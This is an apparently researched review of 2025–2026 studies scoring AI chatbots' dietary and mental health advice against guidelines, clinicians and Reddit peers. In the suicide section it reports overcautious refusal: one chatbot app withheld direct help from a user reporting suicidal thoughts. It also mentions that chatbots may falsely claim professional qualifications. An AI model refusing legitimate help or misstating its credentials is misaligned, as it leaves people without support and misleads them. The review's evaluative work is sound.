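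Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal (2026), in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents*, found a wider gap. They invented four 15-year-olds: an overweight boy, an obese boy, an overweight girl and an obese girl. Five chatbots each wrote three days of meals for each teenager, or 60 daily menus, and a dietitian wrote a one-day menu for each as the reference. The chatbots' menus contained on average 695 kcal less than the dietitian's. They also contained 115 g less carbohydrate, which accounts for about two-thirds of the energy difference.

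Scorers need to measure protein both in grams and as a percentage of energy. The chatbots' menus contained about 20 g less protein than the dietitian's because they contained much less food, even though protein supplied a larger share of their energy (21.5% to 23.7%, compared with 18% to 20%). The article's own discussion mistakenly describes the 20 g difference as an excess.

Part of the energy gap reflects a difference in aims. The sample request, in a teenager's plain words, was for a weight-loss plan. The dietitian planned a deficit of 500 kcal a day for the obese teenagers but none for the overweight ones, because guidance for that group is to hold weight steady or gain it more slowly. A chatbot that cut an overweight girl's energy intake did what she had asked but departed from the guidance, and it should have told her that dieting is not the usual advice at her weight. It chose the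 wrong goal, but it did not necessarily miscalculate the energy in the food. Dobrowolski's results are stronger evidence that chatbots get quantities wrong, because the chatbots were given the target.

Even the reference menus drew 36% to 37% of their energy from fat, slightly above the 25% to 35% range that Bilen and colleagues cite for adolescents. The chatbots' menus drew 41.5% to 44.5%. Plans for adults with type 2 diabetes show a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models as Clinical Nutrition Decision Tools* (2026), three models supplied significantly less energy than a dietitian's reference diet, and every model except Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied significantly less carbohydrate.

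### Protein for patients with liver disease

A low-protein plan is especially risky for someone with cirrhosis, advanced scarring of the liver, because many of these patients are already losing muscle. Some also develop hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion that occurs when the liver no longer clears toxins such as ammonia from the blood. Although the body makes ammonia from protein, a low-protein diet wastes muscle, which helps to dispose of ammonia. European and American guidelines therefore advise against routinely restricting protein and recommend about 1.2 to 1.5 g per kilogram of body weight a day.

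*Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots follow this advice. The researchers wrote 36 cases: 12 patients with uncomplicated cirrhosis, 12 with ascites (fluid in the abdomen) and 12 who had recovered from encephalopathy. In May 2026 they submitted each case once to the free web versions of four chatbots, which produced 144 answers. Three senior clinicians, one of them a registered dietitian, scored every answer without knowing which chatbot had written it.

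Each group of patients had its own checklist of seven equally weighted points. The clinicians gave no credit for vague phrases such as "adequate protein". An answer had to state a protein target in the recommended range, which is 79 to 99 g a day for a patient weighing 66 kg, the average in the encephalopathy group. An answer that gave both right and wrong advice on a point got no credit for it unless it explicitly corrected the error.

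The clinicians also recorded major errors and harm flags, separately from the checklist. A major error was any of six listed mistakes, such as restricting protein needlessly. A harm flag marked any recommendation that could plausibly injure a patient who followed it without professional correction.

| Chatbot | Average score out of 7, all cases | Average score out of 7, after encephalopathy | Answers with a major error (of 36) | Answers with a harm flag (of 36) |
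|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | 6.97 | 6.92 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 6.94 | 6.92 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen | 6.44 | 5.36 | 11 | 8 |

Scores for the patients with uncomplicated cirrhosis or ascites were almost perfect, but the encephalopathy cases accounted for 16 of the 17 answers with a major error. In the 12 encephalopathy cases, Qwen never explicitly rejected routine protein restriction and gave an adequate protein target only four times. It earned all the other points, such as those for small frequent meals and a late-evening snack. Because the checklist weighted every item equally, Qwen still averaged 5.36 on these cases, 77% of the maximum, although 11 of the 12 answers contained a major error.

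Six of the 17 answers with a major error received no harm flag. Liu and colleagues counted it as an error, for example, to advise cutting protein temporarily if the confusion returned, but left the clinicians to judge whether an error was likely to hurt anyone. Ten of the 11 harm flags concerned protein. The other concerned a DeepSeek answer that told a patient with ascites to drink less without giving a medical reason.

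The high scores probably overstate the quality of the advice patients would get. Each chatbot received a prompt to act as a physician specializing in clinical nutrition and to give daily protein intake, eating pattern and foods to restrict, which covers much of the checklist. A patient who typed "what should I eat with cirrhosis?" might not get a protein target. The clinicians also scored the stated target without adding up the protein in the suggested meals, so a menu like those Çalık and colleagues found could have passed.

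Liu and colleagues refined their detailed scoring rules after the chatbots had answered, then finalized the rules and had every answer scored again. The scorers had helped develop the framework, which may partly explain why they agreed so well on harm flags (kappa 0.75). ChatGPT made no major errors, which is encouraging, but with only 36 answers its true rate of major errors could still be as high as 9.6%.

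### When one patient's guidelines conflict

The guidelines for cirrhosis agree on protein, but guidelines for different diseases can conflict. Panels usually write guidelines for one disease at a time, so a patient with two diseases may be unable to follow both sets of advice. Diabetes guidelines, for instance, recommend whole grains and legumes, which contain potassium and phosphorus that people with kidney disease may need to limit. This kind of conflict can arise even when each guideline is right about its own disease, unlike a dispute between two panels over the same question.

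Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) included conflicts between dietary guidelines in their test, described in *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*. They wrote 76 vignettes in Turkish and English about patients with one, two or three of six conditions: type 2 diabetes, kidney disease, high blood pressure, obesity, gout and coeliac disease. Nine models had to set daily targets, write a one-day menu and explain what needed special care. A panel of language models scored the 1,368 answers against weighted checklists, and no judge scored a model from its own developer.

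No single guideline settles the conflicts between dietary advice for different diseases, so Göz and colleagues first drew up 53 rules and thresholds from guidelines. A dietitian approved 49 of them and corrected four. The acceptable protein range was 0.8 to 1.5 g per kilogram of body weight a day for diabetes and 0.55 to 0.8 g for kidney disease, so a patient with both diseases can satisfy both ranges only at exactly 0.8 g. Whether the answer should restrict foods rich in potassium depended partly on the patient's blood potassium level and medicines.

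The target ranges for obesity and kidney disease do not overlap. One vignette describes a lightly active 46-year-old woman with both conditions who weighs 91.5 kg. The dietitian's rules use an adjusted weight of 66.7 kg, which is her ideal weight plus a quarter of her weight above that. The next table compares her targets with the answer from GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The obesity column applies the study's rules for patients without kidney disease.

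| Daily target | Obesity alone | With kidney disease | GPT-6 Luna's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 67–100 g | 37–53 g | About 50 g |
| Energy | About 1,310–1,560 kcal | 1,668–1,868 kcal | About 1,500 kcal |

To resolve the protein conflict, the answer had to apply the kidney limit, with gradual weight loss and monitoring for malnutrition. All three judges agreed that it did. To resolve the energy conflict, it had to provide at least 25 kcal per kilogram of adjusted weight. It recommended 1,500 kcal, which would suit a woman whose only condition was obesity but is 168 kcal below the minimum for this patient. The answer therefore resolved one of the two conflicts, although it covered 68% of the weighted checklist.

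Two of the three judges also flagged the energy target as a critical safety problem, which seems severe for a gap of that size. Göz and colleagues acknowledge that such deviations could cause malnutrition or faster loss of kidney function over time, but not immediate harm. They also accept that other targets might be correct where guidelines leave room for judgement.

Estimates of energy needs vary between studies. Göz and colleagues multiplied resting energy use by 1.2 for sedentary adults, while Bilen and colleagues used 1.55 for sedentary teenagers. The age groups differ and both choices may be reasonable, but for someone who uses 1,600 kcal at rest, the two factors give estimates 560 kcal apart.

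The results for all nine models are below, with the English figure first and the Turkish second. Advice counts as a clinical hazard if most of the judges flagged it, for example for recommending a contraindicated food or an unsafe dose of medicine.

| Model | Weighted checklist covered | Conflicts fully resolved | Answers with a clinical hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% / 92% | 89% / 86% | 0.0% / 3.9% |
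| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% / 90% | 80% / 83% | 1.3% / 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87% / 87% | 75% / 66% | 2.6% / 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% / 83% | 67% / 64% | 11.8% / 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85% / 85% | 64% / 57% | 11.8% / 22.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% / 86% | 64% / 73% | 14.5% / 19.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% / 44% | 5% / 0% | 30.3% / 52.6% |
| Cosmos-8B | 39% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 59.2% / 72.4% |
| Trendyol-LLM-7B | 27% / 26% | 0% / 0% | 60.5% / 65.8% |

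The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covered 81% to 92% of the checklist but fully resolved 57% to 89% of the conflicts. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because a partly correct answer earned half a point for coverage but nothing for conflict resolution. With half points for both, the nine models together scored 0.59 on conflicts and 0.65 on the other things an answer had to include. Conflicts were still the weakest area, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures.

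The overall score barely reflects this weakness, because only 60 of the 816 checklist items concerned conflicts. English answers covered 71% of the checklist both for patients with one disease and for those with a conflicting pair of diseases. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same coverage in English, but Luna resolved 11 percentage points more of the conflicts, a difference that a hospital comparing models by coverage alone would miss.

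Turkish answers covered two percentage points less than English ones on average, mainly because of the four open models. Cosmos-8B and Trendyol-LLM-7B, both adapted for Turkish, came last even on the use of local foods and household measures. A model adapted for Turkish therefore won't necessarily give Turkish patients better dietary advice. However, both models are small, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the adaptation itself helped.

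To check the judges, the dietitian scored 300 checklist items without seeing their verdicts and agreed with the panel on 271 (kappa 0.87). Because she had also approved the rules, this shows that the judges applied her standard well, but another dietitian might have set a different one. The judges agreed much less about safety, and were unanimous on whether an answer contained a critical safety problem in only 45% of cases.

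Earlier chatbots did much worse on patients with several diseases. Göz and colleagues cite two studies that Ponzo and colleagues published in 2024. In *Is ChatGPT an effective tool for providing dietary advice?*, ChatGPT-3.5's advice was 55% to 73% appropriate for single diseases but contradictory for a patient with diabetes, obesity and kidney disease. In a later comparison of ten chatbots on one complex case, three recommended both more and less protein, and none exceeded 50% accuracy. The leading models now settle most such conflicts, at least when the case description includes every relevant fact. The studies used different scales, so comparing their percentages would not show how much chatbots have improved.

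### Ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets

Few users supply their kidney function and a list of medicines. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to those people normally ask in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*. They collected 192 candidate questions about vegetarian and vegan diets from search trends, forums and health websites, kept 58, and had ten members of the public improve the wording. In May 2026 they asked five chatbots each question once, with no instructions about how to answer. Five raters trained in clinical nutrition then scored the 290 answers against reference points drawn from guidelines and reviews, without knowing which chatbot had written them.

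A majority of raters judged 47 answers (16%) potentially unsafe. The share of safe answers ranged from 75.9% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, to 89.7% for DeepSeek, but no difference between two chatbots was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The differences between questions were much clearer, as all 47 unsafe answers came from just 14 questions. About two-thirds of the answers to those questions were unsafe. The other 44 questions produced no unsafe answers, so every chatbot would have scored 100% on safety in a test of only those questions.

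The risky questions covered topics such as sources of vitamin B12, iodine from seaweed, selenium from Brazil nuts, pregnancy, infant feeding and kidney disease. Many of the unsafe answers were partly right. For example, Brazil nuts supply selenium, but the amount varies so much that someone who eats them freely may get too much. Numbness or tingling in a vegan can be a sign of B12 deficiency, so an answer that lists foods containing B12 without urging a medical check may delay treatment.

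Readable answers were not always safe. Gemini's answers were generally the easiest to read, but 12 of its 58 were potentially unsafe, the second-highest number.

The 16% is not comparable with the 8% rate of harm flags in the cirrhosis study. Zhou and colleagues allowed raters to mark an answer as unsafe for leaving out an important warning, whereas Liu and colleagues counted only harmful recommendations in the answer.

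### A man who replaced table salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a poisoning to which a missing warning may have contributed. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily for psychiatric care.

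Blood tests showed an implausibly high chloride level. The common chloride test also responds to bromide, a related substance that doctors once prescribed as a sedative. Poison specialists helped the team identify bromide poisoning. The man's bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital with fluids and, for a time, an antipsychotic.

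As he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the advice he found was only about sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He had read in the chatbot's reply that bromide can replace chloride, though Eichenberger and colleagues think the reply probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning.

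The report gives good evidence that the man had bromide poisoning caused by the sodium bromide, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT's part. Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what he had asked, whether he had mentioned food or what warnings he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer and noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes his account plausible but does not confirm it. A single case also cannot show how often such harm occurs, or whether he would have found bromide some other way.

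A concordance test would probably have missed the problem. Guidelines on salt recommend eating less sodium, and a checklist drawn from them would not mention bromide, because guideline panels do not expect people to use it as a salt substitute. A separate safety rating could catch the fault, but only if the researchers thought to ask what can replace chloride. Even then, the result would depend on the rating rule. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a chemistry question, so raters who followed Liu and colleagues' rule might find no harmful recommendation. Raters who followed Zhou and colleagues' rule could mark the answer unsafe because it did not warn against eating bromide.

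## Mental health advice from AI, clinicians and online peers

Advice on depression is harder to check than a meal plan, whose nutrients a dietitian can add up, because the guidelines recommend care that lasts for weeks or months. The clinician assesses the risk of suicide, matches the treatment to the severity of the illness and the patient's wishes, and follows up to see whether it is working. A single chatbot reply can cover only part of this care.

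Most studies have nevertheless scored single replies, and several have compared them with what clinicians say about the same cases. This comparison is useful because clinicians also fall short of guidelines, as the chart audits found. Comparing chatbot replies with advice from online peers is also useful, because many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have asked strangers online.

### What a single reply can show

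In its depression guideline, NICE tells clinicians to always ask directly about suicidal thoughts and intent, and to refer a person urgently if there is considerable immediate risk. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, NICE advises clinicians treating less severe depression to consider the least intrusive option first, such as guided self-help. They should not routinely offer antidepressants as the first treatment unless the patient prefers them.

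| Recommendation | What one reply can show | What takes a whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts and intent | Whether the reply asks | Whether the model acts properly on the answer |
| Refer urgently if there is considerable immediate risk | Whether the reply does so when the user states the danger | Whether the model notices danger that emerges gradually |
| Match treatment to severity and preference | Whether the advice suits the severity given in the question | Whether the model finds out severity and preference by asking |
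| Warn that agitation, anxiety and suicidal thoughts may increase early in treatment | Whether the warning is there | Whether the model later checks for these symptoms |
| Review treatment regularly | Whether the reply advises a review and says when | Whether the review takes place and changes the advice |

Testing the last column requires a simulated patient, such as a psychiatrist or another language model playing the role. The studies below mostly cover the middle column.

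Checklists for that column also need a date. According to its *Update information*, NICE clarified its advice on first-line treatment for less severe depression in October 2025 and added details in December about when to first review antidepressant treatment. An older checklist may lack both changes, although NICE classed them as minor.

### The same cases for models and professionals

Levkovich (2025), in *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, gave four language models six written cases: depression, depression with suicidal thoughts, early schizophrenia, chronic schizophrenia, social phobia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The study compared their answers with the opinions of 1,536 general practitioners (GPs), psychiatrists and clinical psychologists, taken from earlier surveys on such cases. The models are now old. Levkovich dates the tests to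 May 2024, but two of the versions named in the article, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came out later that year.

The table shows how often each group recommended a selection of measures. The model column gives the lowest and highest of the four models.

| Case and measure | GPs | Psychiatrists | Psychologists | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression: see a GP | 95% | 91% | 76% | 81–100% |
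| Depression: antidepressants | 80% | 80% | 59% | 60–100% |
| Suicidal thoughts: telephone counselling | 89% | 61% | 83% | 100% |
| Social phobia: telephone counselling | 76% | 44% | 35% | 86–100% |
| PTSD: see a psychologist | 96% | 81% | 99% | 60–100% |
| Early schizophrenia: admission to a psychiatric ward | 76% | 78% | 59% | 5–95% |

The models recommended most kinds of help more often than the professionals did. This would score well on a checklist that only gives credit for including recommended measures, but it fits poorly with a guideline under which clinicians choose between treatments. For example, a psychiatrist who doesn't suggest a telephone helpline for social phobia may have left it out on purpose.

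The last row shows that Claude recommended admission in 5% of its answers on early schizophrenia and ChatGPT-4 in 95%, so an average for "AI" would not describe either model. The three professions differed far less from one another.

The diagnostic results need more caution because Levkovich counted a model's diagnosis as correct if it contained certain strings of letters. For depression with suicidal thoughts, it had to contain both "depress" and "suicid". ChatGPT-4 scored 100% on this case, the other models 5% to 11%, and the professionals 12%. Professionals identified plain depression 95% of the time, so their 12% almost certainly reflects how they worded the diagnosis. A similar rule may have lowered ChatGPT-4's score on early schizophrenia, which was 55%, because an answer had to include "schizophrenia" or "psychosis", and "psychotic disorder" includes neither.

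Agreeing with professionals is also different from agreeing with a guideline. A systematic review by Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, describes a study of depression cases in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often recommended psychotherapy and physicians more often recommended medication. For less severe depression, the models' preference is closer to NICE's advice, so a scorer who used the physicians as the standard would mark down the better answer.

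### Judging replies to a suicidal person

McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, used the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, a test that many groups of clinicians had already taken. It presents 24 remarks by a suicidal patient, each with two possible replies from a helper. The test-taker rates every reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). The score is the sum of the differences between these ratings and those of a panel of suicide experts, so a lower score is better.

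| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 |
| American counsellors, after training in suicide intervention | 41.0 |
| American doctoral students in clinical psychology | 45.4 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 |
| Experienced volunteers at a Belgian crisis line | 47.5 |
| Belgian GPs | 51.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 |
| The same American counsellors, before training | 54.7 |
| Italian psychiatrists | 55.7 |
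| Italian GPs | 91.1 |

Claude's score amounts to a difference of about three-quarters of a point per reply. Whether a model beats GPs depends on which GPs it is compared with, since the Belgian and Italian groups are 40 points apart. All three models rated the replies too highly, by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 points compared with the experts. This error is worrying because a model that rates a poor reply as acceptable might also write one. The test does not show whether it would, and McBain and colleagues acknowledge that judging a conversation is a different skill from taking part in it.

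### Which questions about suicide chatbots answer

In a later study, much of the same team examined the chatbots' own replies. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 30 questions that 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had rated for the risk of harm from a direct answer. The questions ranged from national statistics and requests for support to requests for dangerous information. In March 2026 the researchers asked each of five models every question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build a model into their own products. A language model classified the 30,000 replies as direct or indirect, and it agreed well with human coders on a sample of 300 (kappa 0.89).

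Nearly all replies to questions at the lower end of the risk scale were direct. For high-risk questions, 48.4% of replies in the apps and 80.1% through the API were direct. For very-high-risk questions, the shares were 4.6% and 24.8%. The apps therefore followed the clinicians' ranking more closely, though they still answered about half of the high-risk questions directly. A company that builds a product on the API without adding its own safeguards may give its users noticeably less protection than the model's own app does.

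The same questions had produced a similar pattern in older models. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) reported that chatbots avoided answering the highest-risk questions directly but were inconsistent on intermediate-risk ones.

Avoiding an answer is right for only some questions. When users asked for advice or support, the apps replied directly 72.4% of the time, compared with 91.2% through the API. In 100 attempts, the Grok app never gave a direct answer to a person who reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, while the same model always did through the API. Some of the indirect replies probably included a link to a helpline, but Cantor and colleagues warn that refusing to engage can itself do harm.

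The clinicians in this study rated the risk of the questions but did not see the replies. The share of direct replies therefore measures only how closely the models' caution matched the clinicians' risk ratings. A direct reply to a high-risk question may be dangerous, or it may address the person's distress and include a crisis line, as 67.5% of direct replies to the two riskiest groups of questions did.

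### Depression in older people

*Large language models for late-life depression* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on questions about depression in people aged 65 and over. A panel of psychiatrists and a geriatric physician approved 90 questions, 60 from patients and 30 from relatives or other carers, split equally between low, moderate and high risk. In July 2026 the researchers put them to ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), Gemini (3.5 Flash) and the Chinese chatbot Doubao (Seed2.0 Pro). Two psychiatrists scored the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them, and a third settled important disagreements.

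Depression in old age is hard to advise on because the same words can describe different illnesses. Sudden confusion may come from an infection, and loss of appetite may put a frail person in danger within days. For each question, the panel therefore decided in advance on the warning signs, which aspects of the patient's age and health had to affect the advice, and one of five levels of urgency, from emergency care to monitoring at home. A reply was acceptable only if it was accurate and safe, recognised everything needed to choose the right action, and did not recommend care less urgent than the panel's level. Strengths in one area could not offset a failure in another, as they can on a weighted checklist.

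| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini | Doubao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable, low-risk questions | 93.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Acceptable, moderate-risk questions | 80.0% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| Acceptable, high-risk questions | 63.3% | 50.0% | 36.7% |
| High-risk questions: care not urgent enough | 16.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| High-risk questions: major safety error | 13.3% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Crisis questions: all five safety steps present | 40.0% | 26.7% | 13.3% |

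Every chatbot performed worst in the situations where a mistake would matter most. The most common major error was failing to recognise a risk of suicide or to respond urgently enough. In a crisis, the chatbots were better at recommending emergency help than at explaining what to do until it arrived. On the 14 high-risk questions from carers, ChatGPT recommended emergency or crisis help in 13 replies but advised against leaving the older person alone in only 11. Doubao recommended emergency or crisis help in 10 replies and advised against leaving the person alone in 6.

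The three chatbots recommended care that was too urgent less often than care that was not urgent enough (25 times versus 43). ChatGPT recommended care that was too urgent in 7 of its 90 replies. Advice cannot be too urgent when a question calls for emergency care, so a fairer rate excludes those questions, which gives 7 of 60, or 12%. A chatbot could avoid every delay by sending everyone to hospital. In a study of cases about military veterans, GPT-4o recommended admission however acute the case was, according to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*

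Xiao and colleagues also asked 30 of the questions again about ten days later. ChatGPT's two replies would have led to the same action in 27 cases, Gemini's in 25 and Doubao's in 22. In four cases, the urgency Doubao recommended changed by two or more levels or switched between emergency care and care at home.

The percentages depend on how strictly the psychiatrists defined an acceptable reply. Without the requirement to recognise particular warning signs and age-related factors, ChatGPT's overall share of acceptable replies rises from 78.9% to 87.8%. If only complete and fully accurate replies count, it falls to 46.7%. The ranking of the chatbots stays the same. Each risk level had only 30 questions, so ChatGPT's 63.3% on high-risk questions has a wide 95% interval, from about 46% to 78%. The researchers asked all questions in English, which may have put Doubao at a disadvantage, and told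 every chatbot to be concise, which may have led all three to omit some safety steps.

The chatbots' answers often fell short of what specialists consider acceptable. No clinician answered the 90 questions, so the results don't show whether a busy GP replying to the same written messages would have done better.

### Sixty-six studies, and how little they settle

Leung and colleagues searched for studies published between November 2022 and March 2026 and found 66 that tested general-purpose models on mental health tasks. Of these, 37 used written cases or simulations, 22 used existing records and only 7 collected data from live use. The most common task was screening and diagnosis, with 29 studies, and just 4 studies dealt with answering patients' questions.

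The review pooled results from the eight screening studies that were similar enough to combine. For GPT-4, sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom the model identifies) was 0.83, and specificity (the share of people without it whom the model correctly clears) was 0.77. If 20 people in a group of 100 had the condition, the model would identify about 17 of them and wrongly flag about 18 of the other 80.

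However, the prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, ran from 0.02 to 1.00 for sensitivity and from 0.10 to 0.99 for specificity. In a new setting, GPT-4 might detect almost all cases or almost none. The analysis pooled studies of depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk, and only GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had enough results to combine, so we can infer very little from the averages about any one condition or about current chatbots.

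Most of the individual studies were of acceptable quality. Of the 48 non-randomised ones, 29 met at least four of five quality criteria. The most common weakness was uncertainty about whether the sample represented real patients. The review used the GRADE approach and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for documentation and monitoring and low for every other task. It excluded self-help outside clinical care, which is how most people use chatbots for their mental health.

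The review's comparisons with humans suggest that models compare best with clinicians when the user wants information. On questions from an online counselling forum, models scored higher overall than human therapists, but 7% to 14% of the models' replies contained medical advice they should not have given. GPT-4o was as accurate as psychiatrists on common questions about antidepressants, though fewer of its replies were clear. In simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, human therapists outperformed GPT-3.5. In another comparison, the models' replies were more generic than therapists' replies and potentially unsafe in crises.

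### Advice from strangers on Reddit

*Evidence-Based Alignment of Reddit Peer Advice for Depression and Anxiety* (Takizawa, Abedin and colleagues, 2026) examines advice from a forum where nobody checks the helpers' qualifications. The researchers collected 1,065 posts mentioning depression or anxiety from Reddit's r/mentalhealth community in August and September 2025, and the highest-ranked comment on each. They used a language model to separate comments that recommended an action from those that offered only sympathy or reflection, then reviewed the ones it classed as advice.

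| Kind of advice | Anxiety (327 posts) | Depression (243 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and medical help | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Managing emotions and thoughts | 25.8% | 15.0% |
| Relationships and social support | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Behaviour and lifestyle | 14.5% | 17.5% |
| Own needs and direction in life | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Crisis and immediate safety | 2.5% | 5.0% |

The researchers then compared the advice with international guidance, including NICE's and the WHO's, and with Australian guidance. Advice counted as aligned if it agreed with both, and as partially aligned if it agreed with only one. They report that the advice was substantially aligned overall, but less so for complicated personal relationships and for crises, where comments sometimes lacked the necessary detail or urgency.

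This finding is weaker than it sounds. Takizawa and colleagues judged alignment for 26 types of advice, not for each comment. If guidelines recommend medication, then the type "medication and treatment" counts as aligned, even if a commenter recommends the wrong drug. Some of the documents used for comparison, such as frameworks on well-being and stigma, are so broad that little sensible advice would conflict with them. The article gives no percentage of aligned comments and no measure of agreement between the people who judged alignment.

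The study still raises the question of what chatbot advice should be compared with. A reply that a psychiatrist would reject may be better than the top comment on a forum, which may be the real alternative for someone with no therapist. But Xiao's 78.9% cannot be compared with "substantial alignment". A fair test would collect replies to the same posts from a chatbot, Reddit and clinicians, and have raters score them all against one checklist without knowing the source. It would also have to include the posts that nobody answered, which this study left out. A chatbot would nearly always reply to those posts, which is an advantage only if the reply is safe.

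### When the advice is to see a professional

Almost every mental health guideline includes advice to seek professional help, so a reply that gives this advice earns a point on almost any checklist. This is also the easiest point to earn, because a model can add the same sentence to every reply, whatever the problem is. The equivocation that Johnson and Gaissmaier found in preventive care often consisted of such advice.

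The argument for referring users to a clinician is that a chatbot cannot do what a clinician does. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) points out that general-purpose chatbots cannot fully assess a user's background or needs, were not designed or approved for mental health support, and may falsely claim professional qualifications. On this view, a chatbot that tries to help in place of a therapist may keep the user from getting proper care.

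The argument against relying on referral to a professional is that many people cannot act on it. In the United States, 137 million people live in areas with a shortage of mental health professionals, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). In a poll by KFF, a health policy research organisation, 19% of those who used AI for health information named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% named the lack of a regular provider. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that, in the same poll, 58% of users followed up with a doctor or other provider after consulting AI, but only 42% with a mental health professional. The figures do not show how many of the rest tried to see one and could not. McBain and colleagues call it a possible missed opportunity when a chatbot cuts a conversation short by giving a hotline number.

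An emergency referral can be useless if it gives the wrong phone number. Scienceline, a science news site, describes a test of 29 chatbots with messages that indicated a growing risk of suicide. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave phone numbers for another country. All 23 would get full credit on a checklist that covers only whether the reply mentions emergency services.

The guidelines settle part of this dispute because they recommend different things at different levels of risk. For someone in immediate danger, they recommend urgent referral, which advice on sleep or exercise cannot replace. But for a woman who has felt low for a month and says she can't afford therapy, "Please talk to a mental health professional" leaves out most of what NICE recommends. A fuller reply would ask about suicidal thoughts, explain guided self-help, describe the changes that mean she should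 see a doctor, and help her look for a free or cheap service. This would give her something to do that day, but it would not solve the problem of access, since guided self-help normally includes support from a trained practitioner.

Scorers can set stricter rules for giving credit for a referral. Xiao and colleagues counted "seek professional help" as a recommendation on urgency only if the reply said when or where to go. An even stricter rule could also require that the service exists in the user's country and that the user can afford it, if the test question states the user's country and what they can afford. Researchers could then report the score with and without the referral item to show how much of a chatbot's agreement with guidelines comes from telling users to seek professional help.

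## Simulated patients and real users

Unlike a single-question test, which gives the model every fact it needs, a conversation test also measures whether the model asks for those facts. Suppose a 65-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has been hurting. A written case might add that the pain comes on when he climbs stairs and has become more frequent this week. In a conversation test, whoever plays the man has the same facts in a script but reveals each one only if the chatbot asks. Suggesting antacids without asking anything is a different mistake from suggesting them after being told about the stairs.

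Researchers can therefore score the process (how many of the guideline's questions the chatbot asked) separately from the result (the diagnosis and treatment), and the two scores can differ widely.

### ERNIE Bot in 384 consultations

*Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot with standardized patients, a method others had used to test doctors. The chatbot was the free version of ERNIE Bot 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu. One trained person played a patient with asthma, and another played a patient with unstable angina, which is chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart that can precede a heart attack. Each stated a main complaint, answered the chatbot's questions from a script and finally asked for a diagnosis. Six senior doctors and pharmacists had checked the scripts, and the researchers scored the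 consultations against Chinese guidelines.

The researchers also varied six facts about the patient: sex, age (55 or 65), urban or non-urban household registration, place of residence, wealth and type of health insurance. Each had two possible values, which made 64 versions of the patient. The researchers ran each version three times for each of two diseases, for a total of 384 consultations.

ERNIE Bot asked few questions, covering 20.3% of the essential items on the guideline checklists overall and only 5.1% for asthma. It still diagnosed asthma correctly in 78.1% of the asthma consultations, presumably because it recognised a typical complaint. This works well when the patient has the typical disease, but Si and colleagues warn that asking so few questions could miss a second illness that the patient does not think to mention.

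In February 2025, the team repeated the test with ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 and sent standardized patients on 40 visits to primary care doctors in Luohe, a city in central China.

| Result | ERNIE Bot 3.5 | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 384 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Essential checklist items covered | 20.3% | 53.3% | 64.6% | 37.1% |
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 92.5% | 100% | 25.0% |
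| At least one suitable drug | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 10.0% |
| At least one unnecessary test | 91.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 35.0% |
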